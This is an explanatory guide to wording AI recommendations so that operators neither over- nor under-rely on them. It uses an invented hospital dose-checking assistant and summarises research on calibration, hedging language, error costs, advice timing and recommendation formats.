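# How to word AI recommendations so that operators rely on them neither too much nor too little

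## Over-reliance, under-reliance and what a message can change

Many AI tools at work make recommendations, and a person decides whether to follow them. For example, a tool might mark a spot on a scan for a radiologist or suggest a decision on an application to a loan officer. Researchers call this AI-assisted or AI-advised decision-making. Its appeal is that the person and the tool together might do better than either would alone, but often they do not, because people follow the tool when it is wrong and overrule it when it is right. The words around a recommendation can make either mistake more likely.

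The operator is the person who uses the tool in their work and decides whether to act on its advice, not the company that deploys the tool. The term comes from research on cockpits and control rooms. For example, a hospital pharmacist might review medication orders with a hypothetical dose-checking assistant. The assistant recommends a dose for each order, and the pharmacist, as the operator, accepts or rejects it.

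### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

Trust is the operator's attitude toward the tool, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is whether the operator acts on the tool's advice. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review that is still influential, distinguished the two because trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust a tool but have no time to use it, or find that using it takes more effort than it saves. Conversely, a pharmacist alone on a night shift may doubt the assistant but accept its doses because they cannot recalculate forty orders by hand before morning.

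A higher trust score is weak evidence that a new message has improved how people rely on a tool. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on a tool appropriately. A new message could make pharmacists like the assistant more but leave their decisions unchanged or make them worse.

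### The two errors

Advice is right or wrong, and the operator accepts or rejects it. That gives four outcomes.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, as when the assistant recommends a full dose for a patient with failing kidneys and the pharmacist approves the overdose. Under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. If the assistant recommends a lower dose for the same patient but the pharmacist dismisses the advice and gives the full dose, the patient gets the same overdose.

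Over-reliance and under-reliance are both older than modern AI. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), writing about automation in general, called them misuse and disuse. Lee and See give an example of each. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

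Many cases of over-reliance stem from automation bias, the tendency to favor an automated suggestion and give too little weight to information that contradicts it. Human-factors researchers divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where someone follows a wrong instruction without verifying it, and errors of omission, where someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. Errors of omission matter for the pharmacist too, who can easily take the lack of a warning from a dose checker as approval.

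One cause of under-reliance, according to Parasuraman and Riley, is false alarms, which multiply when designers overlook how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose one order in a thousand contains a serious overdose, and the assistant flags every overdose but also 1% of the safe orders. The pharmacist then sees about ten false alarms for every real one and gets into the habit of dismissing alarms, because doing so is usually correct.

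A second source of under-reliance is algorithm aversion, a term from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first study, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer and forecast how well business students had done. They then chose whether their own forecasts or those of a statistical model would decide their bonus. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it err, were less likely to choose it than those who had not. This held even for people who had seen the model beat the human forecaster, and the pattern appeared across five studies. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after the same mistake. Aversion is not universal, as other researchers have found people preferring algorithmic advice. Still, one conspicuously wrong dose from the assistant may lead operators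 to reject many of its later recommendations that are correct.

### Moving acceptance or improving discrimination

A message can affect over-reliance and under-reliance in two ways. It can change how often the operator accepts advice, right or wrong (overall acceptance), or improve how well the operator tells right advice from wrong (discrimination). Lowering acceptance reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance, while better discrimination can reduce both.

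Suppose the assistant gives advice on twenty orders and is right on ten and wrong on ten. This accuracy is too low for a real hospital tool, but the even split makes the errors easy to count. With no message, the pharmacist accepts eight of the right recommendations and six of the wrong ones. Now suppose the assistant adds one of two messages, both of which are illustrations whose wording nobody has tested.

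The first is a general warning, the same on every order: "AI can make mistakes. Check this recommendation before you accept it."

The second includes details that the software fills in for each order: "Calculated for a weight of 62 kg (today) and the kidney test of 3 March. Compare both with the chart."

The results, also invented, might look like this:

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted (over-reliance) | Right advice rejected (under-reliance) | Total accepted | Total errors |
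|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 8 | 6 | 2 | 14 | 8 |
| General warning | 7 | 5 | 3 | 12 | 8 |
| Case details | 9 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 4 |

The general warning makes the pharmacist slightly more reluctant to accept any recommendation. The pharmacist accepts one fewer wrong dose but rejects one more right dose, so the number of errors stays at eight. With the case details, the pharmacist notices that three of the wrong recommendations rest on an outdated kidney test and rejects them. The pharmacist also accepts a right recommendation that had seemed doubtful, because its figures match the chart. Errors fall to four. Three of these are wrong recommendations that the pharmacist still accepts, because neither the weight nor the test date would reveal their faults.

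In both cases the pharmacist accepts twelve of twenty recommendations. A manager who looked only at the acceptance rate would see no difference between the messages. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows how much accuracy can vary at the same acceptance rate. If a tool is right two times in three and people follow it two times in three, their final decisions can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100% correct, depending on which recommendations they follow.

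The trade is even only when the assistant is right as often as it is wrong. Suppose instead that it is right on 950 orders out of 1,000, which is closer to a tool someone might buy, and that a general warning lowers acceptance of right and wrong advice alike by ten percentage points. The pharmacist now accepts five fewer wrong doses and rejects 95 more right ones. Whoever adds the warning is choosing, knowingly or not, to risk more wrong rejections in order to prevent some wrong acceptances. That may be a good choice if a wrong acceptance can kill and a wrong rejection leads to a phone call to the ward, but it is a poor one if rejecting the advice means that a patient goes without a needed correction.

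In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) formalize this distinction. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who must accept the same share of advice as the real person but picks the best cases to accept. Any loss this ideal decision-maker still has, compared with one free to accept any share, comes from accepting too much or too little. The rest of the real person's loss comes from poor discrimination, meaning that they accept the wrong items. In the pharmacist example, loss is the number of errors on the twenty orders, and we can assume the ideal decision-maker knows which advice is right. If they had to accept fourteen recommendations, they would accept all ten right ones and four wrong ones. So four of the pharmacist's original eight errors come from accepting too often, and four from poor discrimination. Under the general warning, two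 errors come from accepting too often and six from poor discrimination. The pharmacist's acceptance rate is closer to the ideal level, but the total is still eight errors.

Guo and colleagues applied their method to an earlier experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. Participants relied on the AI more than was ideal, but this explained very little of their loss in performance. Nearly all of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so a message that only made them accept the AI's advice less often would have helped little.

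Tests of actual messages show both patterns, though the evidence is thin. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer LSAT logic questions and estimate the number of beans in a jar, first alone and then with advice from the language model GPT-4o, some of it deliberately wrong. On the logic questions, when the advice differed from a person's first answer and came with nothing added, people switched to right advice 66% of the time and to wrong advice 56% of the time, so they distinguished poorly between the two. Highlighting the words the model was uncertain about cut switching to wrong advice to 38%. Switching to right advice also fell, to 52%, though that drop could be chance.

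A fixed line reminding people to verify the information did better than the invented warning above. On the logic questions, people who saw it followed right advice 71% of the time and wrong advice 44% of the time, the only significant improvement in the balance between the two. Bo and colleagues suggest that the line added just enough friction to interrupt a habit of accepting advice. However, no intervention improved the balance on the bean jars, and the logic result comes from only two questions in a session of about ten minutes. A general warning can sometimes help people tell right advice from wrong, but this evidence doesn't show that it reliably will.

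Adding reasons to the advice is no safer. In a large preregistered experiment reported in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), explanations alone raised reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People over-relied less when they were given source citations or could spot inconsistencies in the wrong explanations. This fits the argument in Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. For example, a user who is told only that a maze has a way out must solve it to be sure, but can check a drawn path at a glance. The kidney-test date in the second message is meant to make the advice easy to check in the same way, though it exposes only one kind of fault.

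### When accepting wrong advice is sensible

The four-outcome table counts every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, which can be unfair to the operator. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance, and object that nobody can apply it until the outcome is known and that it can give opposite verdicts on identical decisions. For example, an operator might accept the same advice on two loan applications that look exactly alike. If one borrower repays and the other defaults, the table counts only one of those acceptances as over-reliance.

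Fok and Weld instead propose strategy-graded reliance, under which reliance is appropriate if the operator accepts advice when they can expect the tool to do better than they would, and rejects it otherwise. They imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and a tool that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, accepting the tool's advice is the sensible choice, even on the rare occasion when the tool turns out to be wrong.

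How well operators rely on a tool depends much on why they expect its advice to be right. If they go only by its track record, they will accept everything from a strong tool, and the pair can never do better than the tool alone. Operators can also consider features of the case. Experienced photographers, for example, leave automatic exposure on until they meet a snowy landscape, where they know it errs. The direction of the advice can matter too. If the dose checker almost never flags a safe order, the pharmacist can act on its warnings quickly and save close reading for the orders it passes.

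Both standards are useful. Testing whether a message works requires counting outcomes over many cases, because the two errors show up only in those counts (the section on testing gives the formulas). For judging one pharmacist's decision on one order, the pharmacist's strategy is the fairer standard. Accepting a wrong dose from an assistant that is right 999 times in 1,000 is not careless in itself. It is careless if a newer kidney test result was open on the screen and the pharmacist had reason to know that the assistant had missed it.

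### Why fluent text hides errors

Language models, which now write many of these recommendations, make it harder to tell right recommendations from wrong ones. A model can present a wrong dose in the same orderly prose as a right one, often, as Bo and colleagues observe, with impressive detail and confidence. A tired colleague's note may at least contain a crossed-out figure or an unfinished sentence that alerts the reader. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, 2024), a Microsoft synthesis of about 50 papers, reports that users often treat the fluency, length and speed of such output as signs that it is accurate. The research it cites for this point dates from 2010, before today's language models, so it is better evidence for the general psychology than for the size of the effect. The synthesis also argues that more text takes longer to verify, which discourages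 people from trying.

Operators also cannot count on feeling doubt when they rely on advice too much or too little. On the logic questions in Bo and colleagues' experiment, people's confidence in their answers rose more after wrong decisions about whether to rely on the advice than after right ones.

The four-outcome table also fits generated text less well because, as Passi and colleagues point out, a single answer can be partly right. The assistant might give the correct dose but the wrong interval between doses in the same sentence. A pharmacist who can only accept or reject the whole sentence has no good option. Showing the dose and interval as separate items lets the pharmacist accept the first and correct the second.

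## Deciding what a message may claim about the tool

Calling a recommendation reliable is a factual claim, so whoever writes the message needs evidence for it. The team first measures how accurate the tool is on each type of case, and then how accurate operators are on the same cases without it. Next, they check whether the tool's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and decide how harmful it would be for operators to rely on it too much or too little. They choose the wording last, because a message written without this information is likely to be too confident for some cases and too cautious for others.

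### Measuring the assistant and the pharmacists on the same orders

Suppose the hospital runs the dose-checking assistant silently on 1,000 past orders, so that its recommendations affect no patient. Two senior pharmacists settle the right dose for each order from the full chart. Other pharmacists then work through the same orders without seeing the assistant's advice. The results, all invented, are these:

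| Type of order | Orders | Assistant right | Pharmacists right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adult orders | 600 | 97% (582) | 90% (540) |
| Adults with reduced kidney function | 300 | 85% (255) | 86% (258) |
| Children | 100 | 63% (63) | 82% (82) |
| All orders | 1,000 | 90% (900) | 88% (880) |

The assistant is 19 percentage points less accurate than the pharmacists on orders for children, but a manager who saw only the bottom row might tell pharmacists to follow it on every order. If pharmacists follow the assistant only on standard adult orders and use their own judgment on the rest, they get 582 + 258 + 82 = 922 orders right, or 92.2%, which is better than either the assistant or the pharmacists alone.

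A type of case is useful only if the software can recognize it before anyone knows the right answer. Age and kidney function qualify because both are in the chart when the order arrives. The language of the notes might matter too. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) reports performance separately for each language, because an overall average can hide poor performance in one language.

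Accuracy figures from small groups of orders are imprecise. The assistant got 63 of 100 children's orders right, so its true accuracy on such orders could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 72%. On the kidney orders, the assistant's and the pharmacists' scores differ by three out of 300, which could easily be chance, so no message to the pharmacist should describe either as better.

Claiming exactly the accuracy measured in a sample is also risky. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) studied models that choose among options and return a probability for each. They looked for a confidence cutoff above which software could accept answers without review and still maintain a promised level of accuracy. When they picked the cutoff because accuracy in a sample had reached that level, accuracy fell short in 147 of 190 evaluations. A method that required a statistical margin met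 the promised level in all 190.

One such rule requires at least 58 test cases with no errors for a claim of 95% accuracy, and 298 for a claim of 99%. It also allows a claim of "at least 95%" for standard adult orders if 582 out of 600 were right, but not "at least 97%".

Accuracy measured in one place may not hold in another. Brom and Weigang set a cutoff for Jev, a commercial model, using English requests, and the promised 95% held in only 8 of 51 other locales (languages as used in particular regions). A hospital should therefore measure the assistant on its own orders, and measure again when the vendor updates the model or the mix of patients changes.

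### Checking whether stated confidence is calibrated

Many tools attach a confidence, such as "92%", to each recommendation. The confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the tool is right, so that recommendations marked 90% are right nine times in ten. The team can't check this from a single recommendation, because it is either right or wrong. They have to group past recommendations by stated confidence and compare the average confidence in each group with the share that were right.

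Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, describe the usual practice as five or ten groups of equal size. Three unequal groups are enough to show the arithmetic on the hospital's 1,000 orders:

| Average stated confidence | Orders | Actually right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 500 | 95% (475) | 4 points too high |
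| 90% | 300 | 88% (264) | 2 points too high |
| 75% | 200 | 80.5% (161) | 5.5 points too low |

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, with each group weighted by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σ (cases in group ÷ all cases) × |share right − average confidence|

Here that gives 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 5.5 = 3.7 percentage points.

ECE is convenient for comparing tools, but it doesn't show whether a tool is overconfident or underconfident. The assistant is overconfident on the orders where its confidence is highest, and those may be the ones a busy pharmacist checks least. ECE also depends on how the team draws the groups. For these reasons, Van Calster and colleagues prefer a plot of stated confidence against the share that proved right, with the uncertainty shown.

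A confidence score can have a low ECE and still not be useful. The assistant is right on 90% of orders, so if it reported 90% confidence on every order, its ECE would be zero, but the score would not help anyone find the hundred wrong doses. The team therefore also needs to know how well the score separates right recommendations from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right recommendation has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the score is no better than chance.

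Some tools do well on this measure. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.956 for the confidence that a DeepSeek model gave with its answers and 0.937 for a Sonnet model, though each answered only 99 trivia questions.

The same stated confidence can mean different things in different tools. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) measured how often models were wrong when they gave an answer a probability of 90% or more. The error rate was 1.7% for Jev 1.13 and 10.8% for Solar Decide. A hospital that switched from Jev 1.13 to Solar Decide and kept the wording "high confidence" would be using it for answers that are wrong about six times as often.

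### Uncertainty words

Language models also express confidence in words such as "likely" or "almost certain". Letting a model choose these words would work only if they followed its internal confidence and readers understood them as the model uses them. Researchers estimate internal confidence from the probabilities that a model assigns to possible answers, or by asking it the same question many times and counting how often its answers agree.

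In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) used repeated answers to test 13 models on 11 sets of questions. For each hedging phrase, they averaged the model's internal confidence across the sentences containing it. Within one set of questions, these averages were fairly stable and predicted confidence in new sentences with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they used averages from one set to predict confidence in another, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29.

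The phrases also differed little. Most models ranked them in a similar order across tasks, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences. So a hedge may be a sign of lower confidence, but readers can learn little from whether a model chose "probably" or "likely".

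Language models generally give probability words their conventional meanings. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to assign a probability to each of eleven expressions from "impossible" to "certain". The models ordered the expressions as people do and mostly gave similar values. The largest difference was on "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. People also disagree among themselves about this word, with some placing it near 0% and others near 50%, which is a good reason to keep it out of messages.

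A model that interprets phrases such as "very likely" correctly may still use them inaccurately. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the values that people give to such phrases with the values that best predicted whether GPT-4o's answers to science questions were right. People put "almost certain" at 0.92 and "very likely" at 0.85, but the fitted values for GPT-4o were 0.68 and 0.36. The exact values deserve little weight, because GPT-4o is an old model and rare phrases leave little data to fit (plain "likely" came out at zero). Even so, a reader who took GPT-4o's "very likely" at face value could greatly overestimate the chance that its answer was right.

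Readers also differ in how they interpret hedges. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, collected about 5,000 judgments from speakers of seven languages, who marked the lowest and highest confidence that a hedged answer seemed to express. In English, these ranges averaged about 23 percentage points. Japanese speakers read the most confident expressions as less certain than speakers of the other languages did, while Italian and Hindi speakers read the least confident ones as more certain.

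Asking the model for a percentage does not avoid the problem. In tests of 23 small and medium-sized model variants, Terranova and colleagues found that stated percentages were the worst calibrated of the measures they compared, which included hedging words. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) similarly found that, in situations that called for uncertainty, the model it examined wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time in words and 80% of the time when it had to give a number. The good results on trivia show that stated percentages are not this unreliable for every model or task.

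Until the hospital has checked the assistant's own words and percentages, the hospital should choose the wording itself, based on the assistant's measured accuracy. The section on incomplete evidence discusses how uncertainty wording affects operators' decisions.

### When the confidence score carries no information

An overconfident score can still be useful. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), Microsoft-Decision-1 had an ECE of 0.331, an average gap of 33 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. But its AUROC was 0.811, so its right answers still tended to have higher confidence than its wrong ones. A team can recalibrate such a score by replacing each stated value with the accuracy measured at that value. If recommendations marked 95% are right 70% of the time, the software treats them as 70% cases.

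In *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction*, Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues (2026) found a confidence score that this kind of repair could not fix. They asked MedGemma, an open medical model, to classify 10,004 images of colorectal tissue and state its confidence in each answer. It stated the same confidence for 96% of the images, and the AUROC was 0.499, no better than chance. MedGemma classified only 40.6% of the images correctly, too few for clinical use, but a more accurate model could have the same fault.

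No wording can fix such a score. If the scores are distributed the same way for right and wrong recommendations, any phrase based on them will be just as common among the wrong ones as among the right ones. The phrase may make pharmacists accept more or fewer recommendations overall, but it can't help them tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Recalibration can't help either. As Van Calster and colleagues note, it changes the scores but keeps their order, so it can't improve the separation between right and wrong recommendations.

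The team needs a different source of information. Sinhal and colleagues asked MedGemma the same question with five different prompts and counted how often the answers agreed. They then simulated sending the images with the least agreement to a specialist. Accuracy on the remaining images was about 12 percentage points higher than when the images to send were chosen at random, averaged over every possible share sent. MedGemma's stated confidence also became informative under one restructured prompt. Developers may therefore be able to get a more informative confidence score by changing the prompt, but they would have to test the result.

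The type of order is already a good signal of how reliable the dose assistant's recommendation is. The pharmacist knows that a recommendation for a child is much more likely to be wrong than one for a standard adult order, whatever confidence the assistant reports. Brom and Weigang prove that no choice of cutoff can raise accuracy above what the information in the input allows. To raise that limit, the hospital would have to give the assistant more information, such as the latest kidney test, or ask it an easier question, such as whether a dose is within the safe range.

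### Pricing the two errors

Accuracy measures how often the assistant is wrong, but how much doubt should make a pharmacist stop depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose the pharmacist can either release the recommended dose or call the prescriber to query it, and that a call always reveals the right dose. Querying a dose that was right does 1 unit of harm, through lost time and delay, and releasing a wrong dose does 20.

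If p is the chance that the dose is wrong, releasing it has an expected loss of 20p. Querying it has an expected loss of 1 − p, because the query is needless only when the dose is right. Querying is therefore better when 20p > 1 − p, or p > 1/21 (about 4.8%).

Brom and Weigang derive a slightly different threshold because they count every query as a harm, including the useful ones. If a missed error is 20 times as bad as a query, the pharmacist should then query when 20p > 1, or p > 5%, which is close to the earlier threshold. If a missed error is only twice as bad, the threshold is 33% when only unnecessary queries count and 50% when all queries do, so the team should decide which queries to count.

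On standard adult orders the assistant's dose is wrong 3% of the time, so the pharmacist can release it after the usual checks. The margin is thin, because the 95% interval for that error rate is about 1.9% to 4.7%. On kidney orders the chance of an error is about 15%, whether the pharmacist trusts the assistant or their own calculation, so these orders are worth querying. The same is true of children's orders.

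If pharmacists released everything the assistant recommended, the 100 wrong doses among the 1,000 orders would produce a loss of 2,000 units. Querying every order would produce a loss of 900, one for each needless call. Releasing the standard adult doses and querying the rest reduces the loss to 360 + 255 + 63 = 678. The policy that got 92.2% of orders right without any queries leaves 78 wrong doses, for a loss of 1,560. A team that looked only at accuracy would have chosen that policy over following the assistant everywhere, and would have missed that querying was better for 400 of the orders.

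With other costs, the same accuracy calls for different messages:

| Cost of a missed wrong dose | Query when the chance of an error exceeds | Orders to query |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.7% | Children |
| 20 | 4.8% | Children and adults with reduced kidney function |
| 50 | 2.0% | All |

A message that had pharmacists make a call for every kidney patient prescribed a mild antacid would waste their time, because a missed error might do 5 units of harm. A missed error with a blood thinner might do 50, so even 97% accuracy doesn't justify a message that encourages them to skip the call.

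People who know the work have to set these costs, and they may disagree. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumor is malignant, to help decide between advanced and conservative surgery. Clinicians from several countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%. At 5%, a surgeon accepts up to 19 unnecessary advanced operations for every necessary one, and at 40%, up to three for every two. If the pharmacists and the managers differ this widely, they should agree before anyone drafts a message, because otherwise the writer will decide for them, perhaps without noticing.

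### Assigning wording to evidence bands

The team can now sort the orders into evidence bands, which are groups of cases with similar measured accuracy that share one form of wording. In the example each type of order is its own band. With a cost of 20 for a missed wrong dose, the messages might make these claims, all of which are illustrations whose wording nobody has tested:

| Evidence band | Claim and request |
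|---|---|
| Standard adult orders | "Reliable in our tests on orders like this. Complete your usual checks." |
| Adults with reduced kidney function | "Wrong about one time in seven on orders like this. Confirm the dose with the prescriber." |
| Children | "Less accurate than our pharmacists on children's doses. Work out the dose yourself, then confirm it with the prescriber." |

Each claim is about a type of order because the hospital measured accuracy by type. "This dose is 97% certain" would overstate the evidence, since the 97% is an average over 600 orders, some riskier than others. A pharmacist has reason to think an error is less likely than average after independently reaching the same dose, and more likely after noticing that a kidney test is outdated. The section on strong evidence covers whether to show operators the accuracy figures at all.

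If the assistant's confidence proves informative, the team can use it to split a band, for example into kidney orders with high and low confidence. Each new band then needs its own accuracy check, based on fewer cases. Keeping the measurement separate from the wording makes the messages easier to revise. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to training models. The method first trains a model's confidence scores to match its internal confidence, then converts the scores into hedging phrases, so the phrases can be changed without retraining the model.

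### When accuracy by type of case is unknown

A hospital may need messages before it has any of these figures, or for a type of order too rare to measure. The vendor's overall accuracy is a poor substitute. In the example, that figure is 90%, but the assistant is right on only 63% of children's orders. The assistant's own confidence is also a poor substitute until someone has checked it on orders of the same type.

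The writer should then make no claim about how accurate the recommendation is, and the message should give the pharmacist no reason to check less than they would without the assistant. The message can still include facts that don't depend on the assistant's accuracy, such as the weight and the test date the dose is based on. The writer can also disclose that accuracy has not been measured: "We have not measured this assistant's accuracy for dialysis patients. Work out the dose as you would without it." This wording is also an untested illustration.

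Meanwhile, the hospital can run the assistant silently on the unmeasured orders, starting with those where a missed error would do the most harm. Under Brom and Weigang's rule, it needs at least 58 error-free cases to claim 95%, and more if any recommendation is wrong. A small hospital might wait months for that many dialysis orders. Pooling them with other kidney patients' orders would be quicker, but it would assume that the assistant is equally accurate on both, which the hospital doesn't yet know.

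## Wording the message that appears with every recommendation

The timing of a recommendation, and whether it names one action or several, can affect what operators do even before they have read it closely. The writer should therefore settle the timing and format first, then the tone, and then whether to add a disclaimer.

### Showing advice before or after the operator's own judgment

The dose assistant could show its dose as soon as the pharmacist opens an order, or wait until the pharmacist has entered a dose of their own. Advice seems to influence people more when they see it first. In *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries of user reviews, people agreed with a summary more when they saw it before the reviews. When they saw it afterward, it often did not change their opinions.

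Access to AI advice can also make people less willing to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The advice came from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, and the researchers chose details that it almost always got wrong.

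In the first four experiments, some participants could ask the model for advice. When no money depended on the answers, people without access to the model declined 17% to 44% of the questions, depending on the experiment, while people with access declined 1% to 6%. The fifth experiment, with 853 people, was closer to using a workplace tool because the advice appeared without anyone asking for it. Without money at stake, participants declined 35% of the questions when they saw no advice and 1% when they did. They answered 27% of the questions correctly without advice and 7% with it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people's average rating of their own confidence was 76 out of 100 with access to advice and 30 without.

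Small payments helped a little. In one version of the fifth experiment, participants earned ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and lost nothing for declining to answer. Those who saw advice declined 7% of the questions and got 14% right, losing an average of about 6.5 cents per question. Those who saw no advice declined 39% and got 27% right, losing less than one cent per question.

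The advice was wrong by design, so these figures show what can happen when a tool fails. They don't show that people with a good tool should decline to answer more often, since reliable advice gives them less reason to say "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether advice that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers by as much.

For a pharmacist, saying "I don't know" means leaving the order unsigned and calling the prescriber. The participants in these experiments could say this at any time but almost stopped doing so, which suggests that a "Not sure" button beside the recommendation would not be enough to keep pharmacists calling.

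Asking operators for their own judgment before showing them the recommendation offers some protection against bad advice. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a randomized experiment in which trainee teachers were less easily misled if they had worked out their own response before they saw the AI's. Their own response may have given them something to compare the advice with. It may also have committed them to that response, so that they would reject good advice too, but the experiment did not measure either process. In a study by Bo and colleagues, everyone answered before seeing any advice, but on the logic questions people given plain advice still switched to wrong answers more than half the time.

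Asking operators to judge a case before they see the AI's recommendation may make them less accurate when the AI is good. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 physicians to two groups that diagnosed written cases with a customized version of GPT-4. One group could use the AI from the start. The other answered first using conventional resources, such as medical references and Google, then saw the AI's assessment and could then revise their answers. The group that had the AI from the start scored 85% overall and the other group scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both scores were higher than the 75% that the second group had scored before seeing the AI's assessment. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the physicians who had the AI from the start scored 8.9% higher. The AI alone averaged 87%, so starting from its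 answer carried little risk.

The trial also revealed a problem with asking an AI for a second opinion. Physicians in that group pasted their own answers into the AI along with the case. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list included all three of a physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had received them and in 3% when it had not, even though it had been instructed to analyze the case independently first. If the dose assistant waits for the pharmacist's dose, the software should therefore keep that dose out of the assistant's calculation. Otherwise the assistant may repeat the pharmacist's mistake, and the pharmacist may take this as confirmation.

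Together, the studies suggest showing the advice first where the assistant is more accurate than the operators, and asking for the operator's judgment first where the assistant is less accurate. In the invented hospital, the assistant would show its dose immediately on standard adult orders, but on children's orders it would wait until the pharmacist had entered a dose. This is an inference from studies of different people and tasks, none of which involved pharmacists, and a hospital would also have to weigh the time pharmacists would spend entering doses.

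### One recommendation, several options or a list to avoid

A message can name one action, offer a choice or warn against the worst actions. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) compared all three in a study of 228 critical care physicians in the United States. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and physicians have to decide how much fluid to give and whether to add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The AI found 100 similar past patients and compared their death rates under twelve treatment plans.

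When the researchers tested the AI on the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations were associated with better outcomes overall than the treatments the original clinicians had chosen. The advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case, such as those where the workable treatments varied widely. The experiment with physicians used six complex cases, because physicians most want help with those, and much of the advice they saw was poor.

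Each physician treated four to six of the cases, choosing among 14 to 16 plans for each. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three formats:

- Recommended Treatment showed the single plan with the lowest estimated risk of death.
- Options to Consider showed two or three plans with a low estimated risk.
- Options to Avoid showed between one and three plans with the highest estimated risk.

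Every physician also decided one randomly chosen case without advice. Five sepsis specialists who had not seen the AI's output rated all the plans in advance, and a decision counted as optimal if the chosen plan had the highest rating for that patient.

| Format | Optimal decisions | Optimal if physicians had always followed the advice (simulated) |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended Treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
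| Options to Consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to Avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians did best with the single recommendation, although the researchers had thought that the less prescriptive formats might help them resist poor advice. The single recommendation's lead was statistically significant only over Options to Avoid. Its leads over Options to Consider (p = 0.14) and no advice (p = 0.077) could be due to chance, so the experiment does not establish that any of the formats is better than no advice.

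Physicians who saw a single recommendation picked the recommended plan in 26.8% of decisions, while unaided physicians picked the same plan in 8.0%. This increase was about as large when the recommendation was poor, which is a sign of over-reliance. Even so, physicians who saw the recommendation did far better than they would have by always following it. This may be because those who did not accept a poor recommendation often seemed to adjust it, for instance by keeping the fluids and changing the vasopressors, and these similar plans were optimal much more often than plans further from the recommendation. For one patient with a kidney infection, the share of physicians who chose to add a vasopressor only if fluid failed was 24 percentage points higher with the single recommendation, even though the AI could not recommend conditional plans.

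The other two formats did not produce this pattern. Physicians who saw Options to Consider picked one of the listed plans in 38.5% of decisions, compared with 15.6% for unaided physicians. They showed little sign of distinguishing good lists from poor ones. When Options to Avoid wrongly warned against a good treatment, 4.1% of physicians chose it, compared with 15.5% without the warning. Sivaraman and colleagues added this analysis after collecting the data, so adjustment is a plausible explanation of the main result but still needs its own test.

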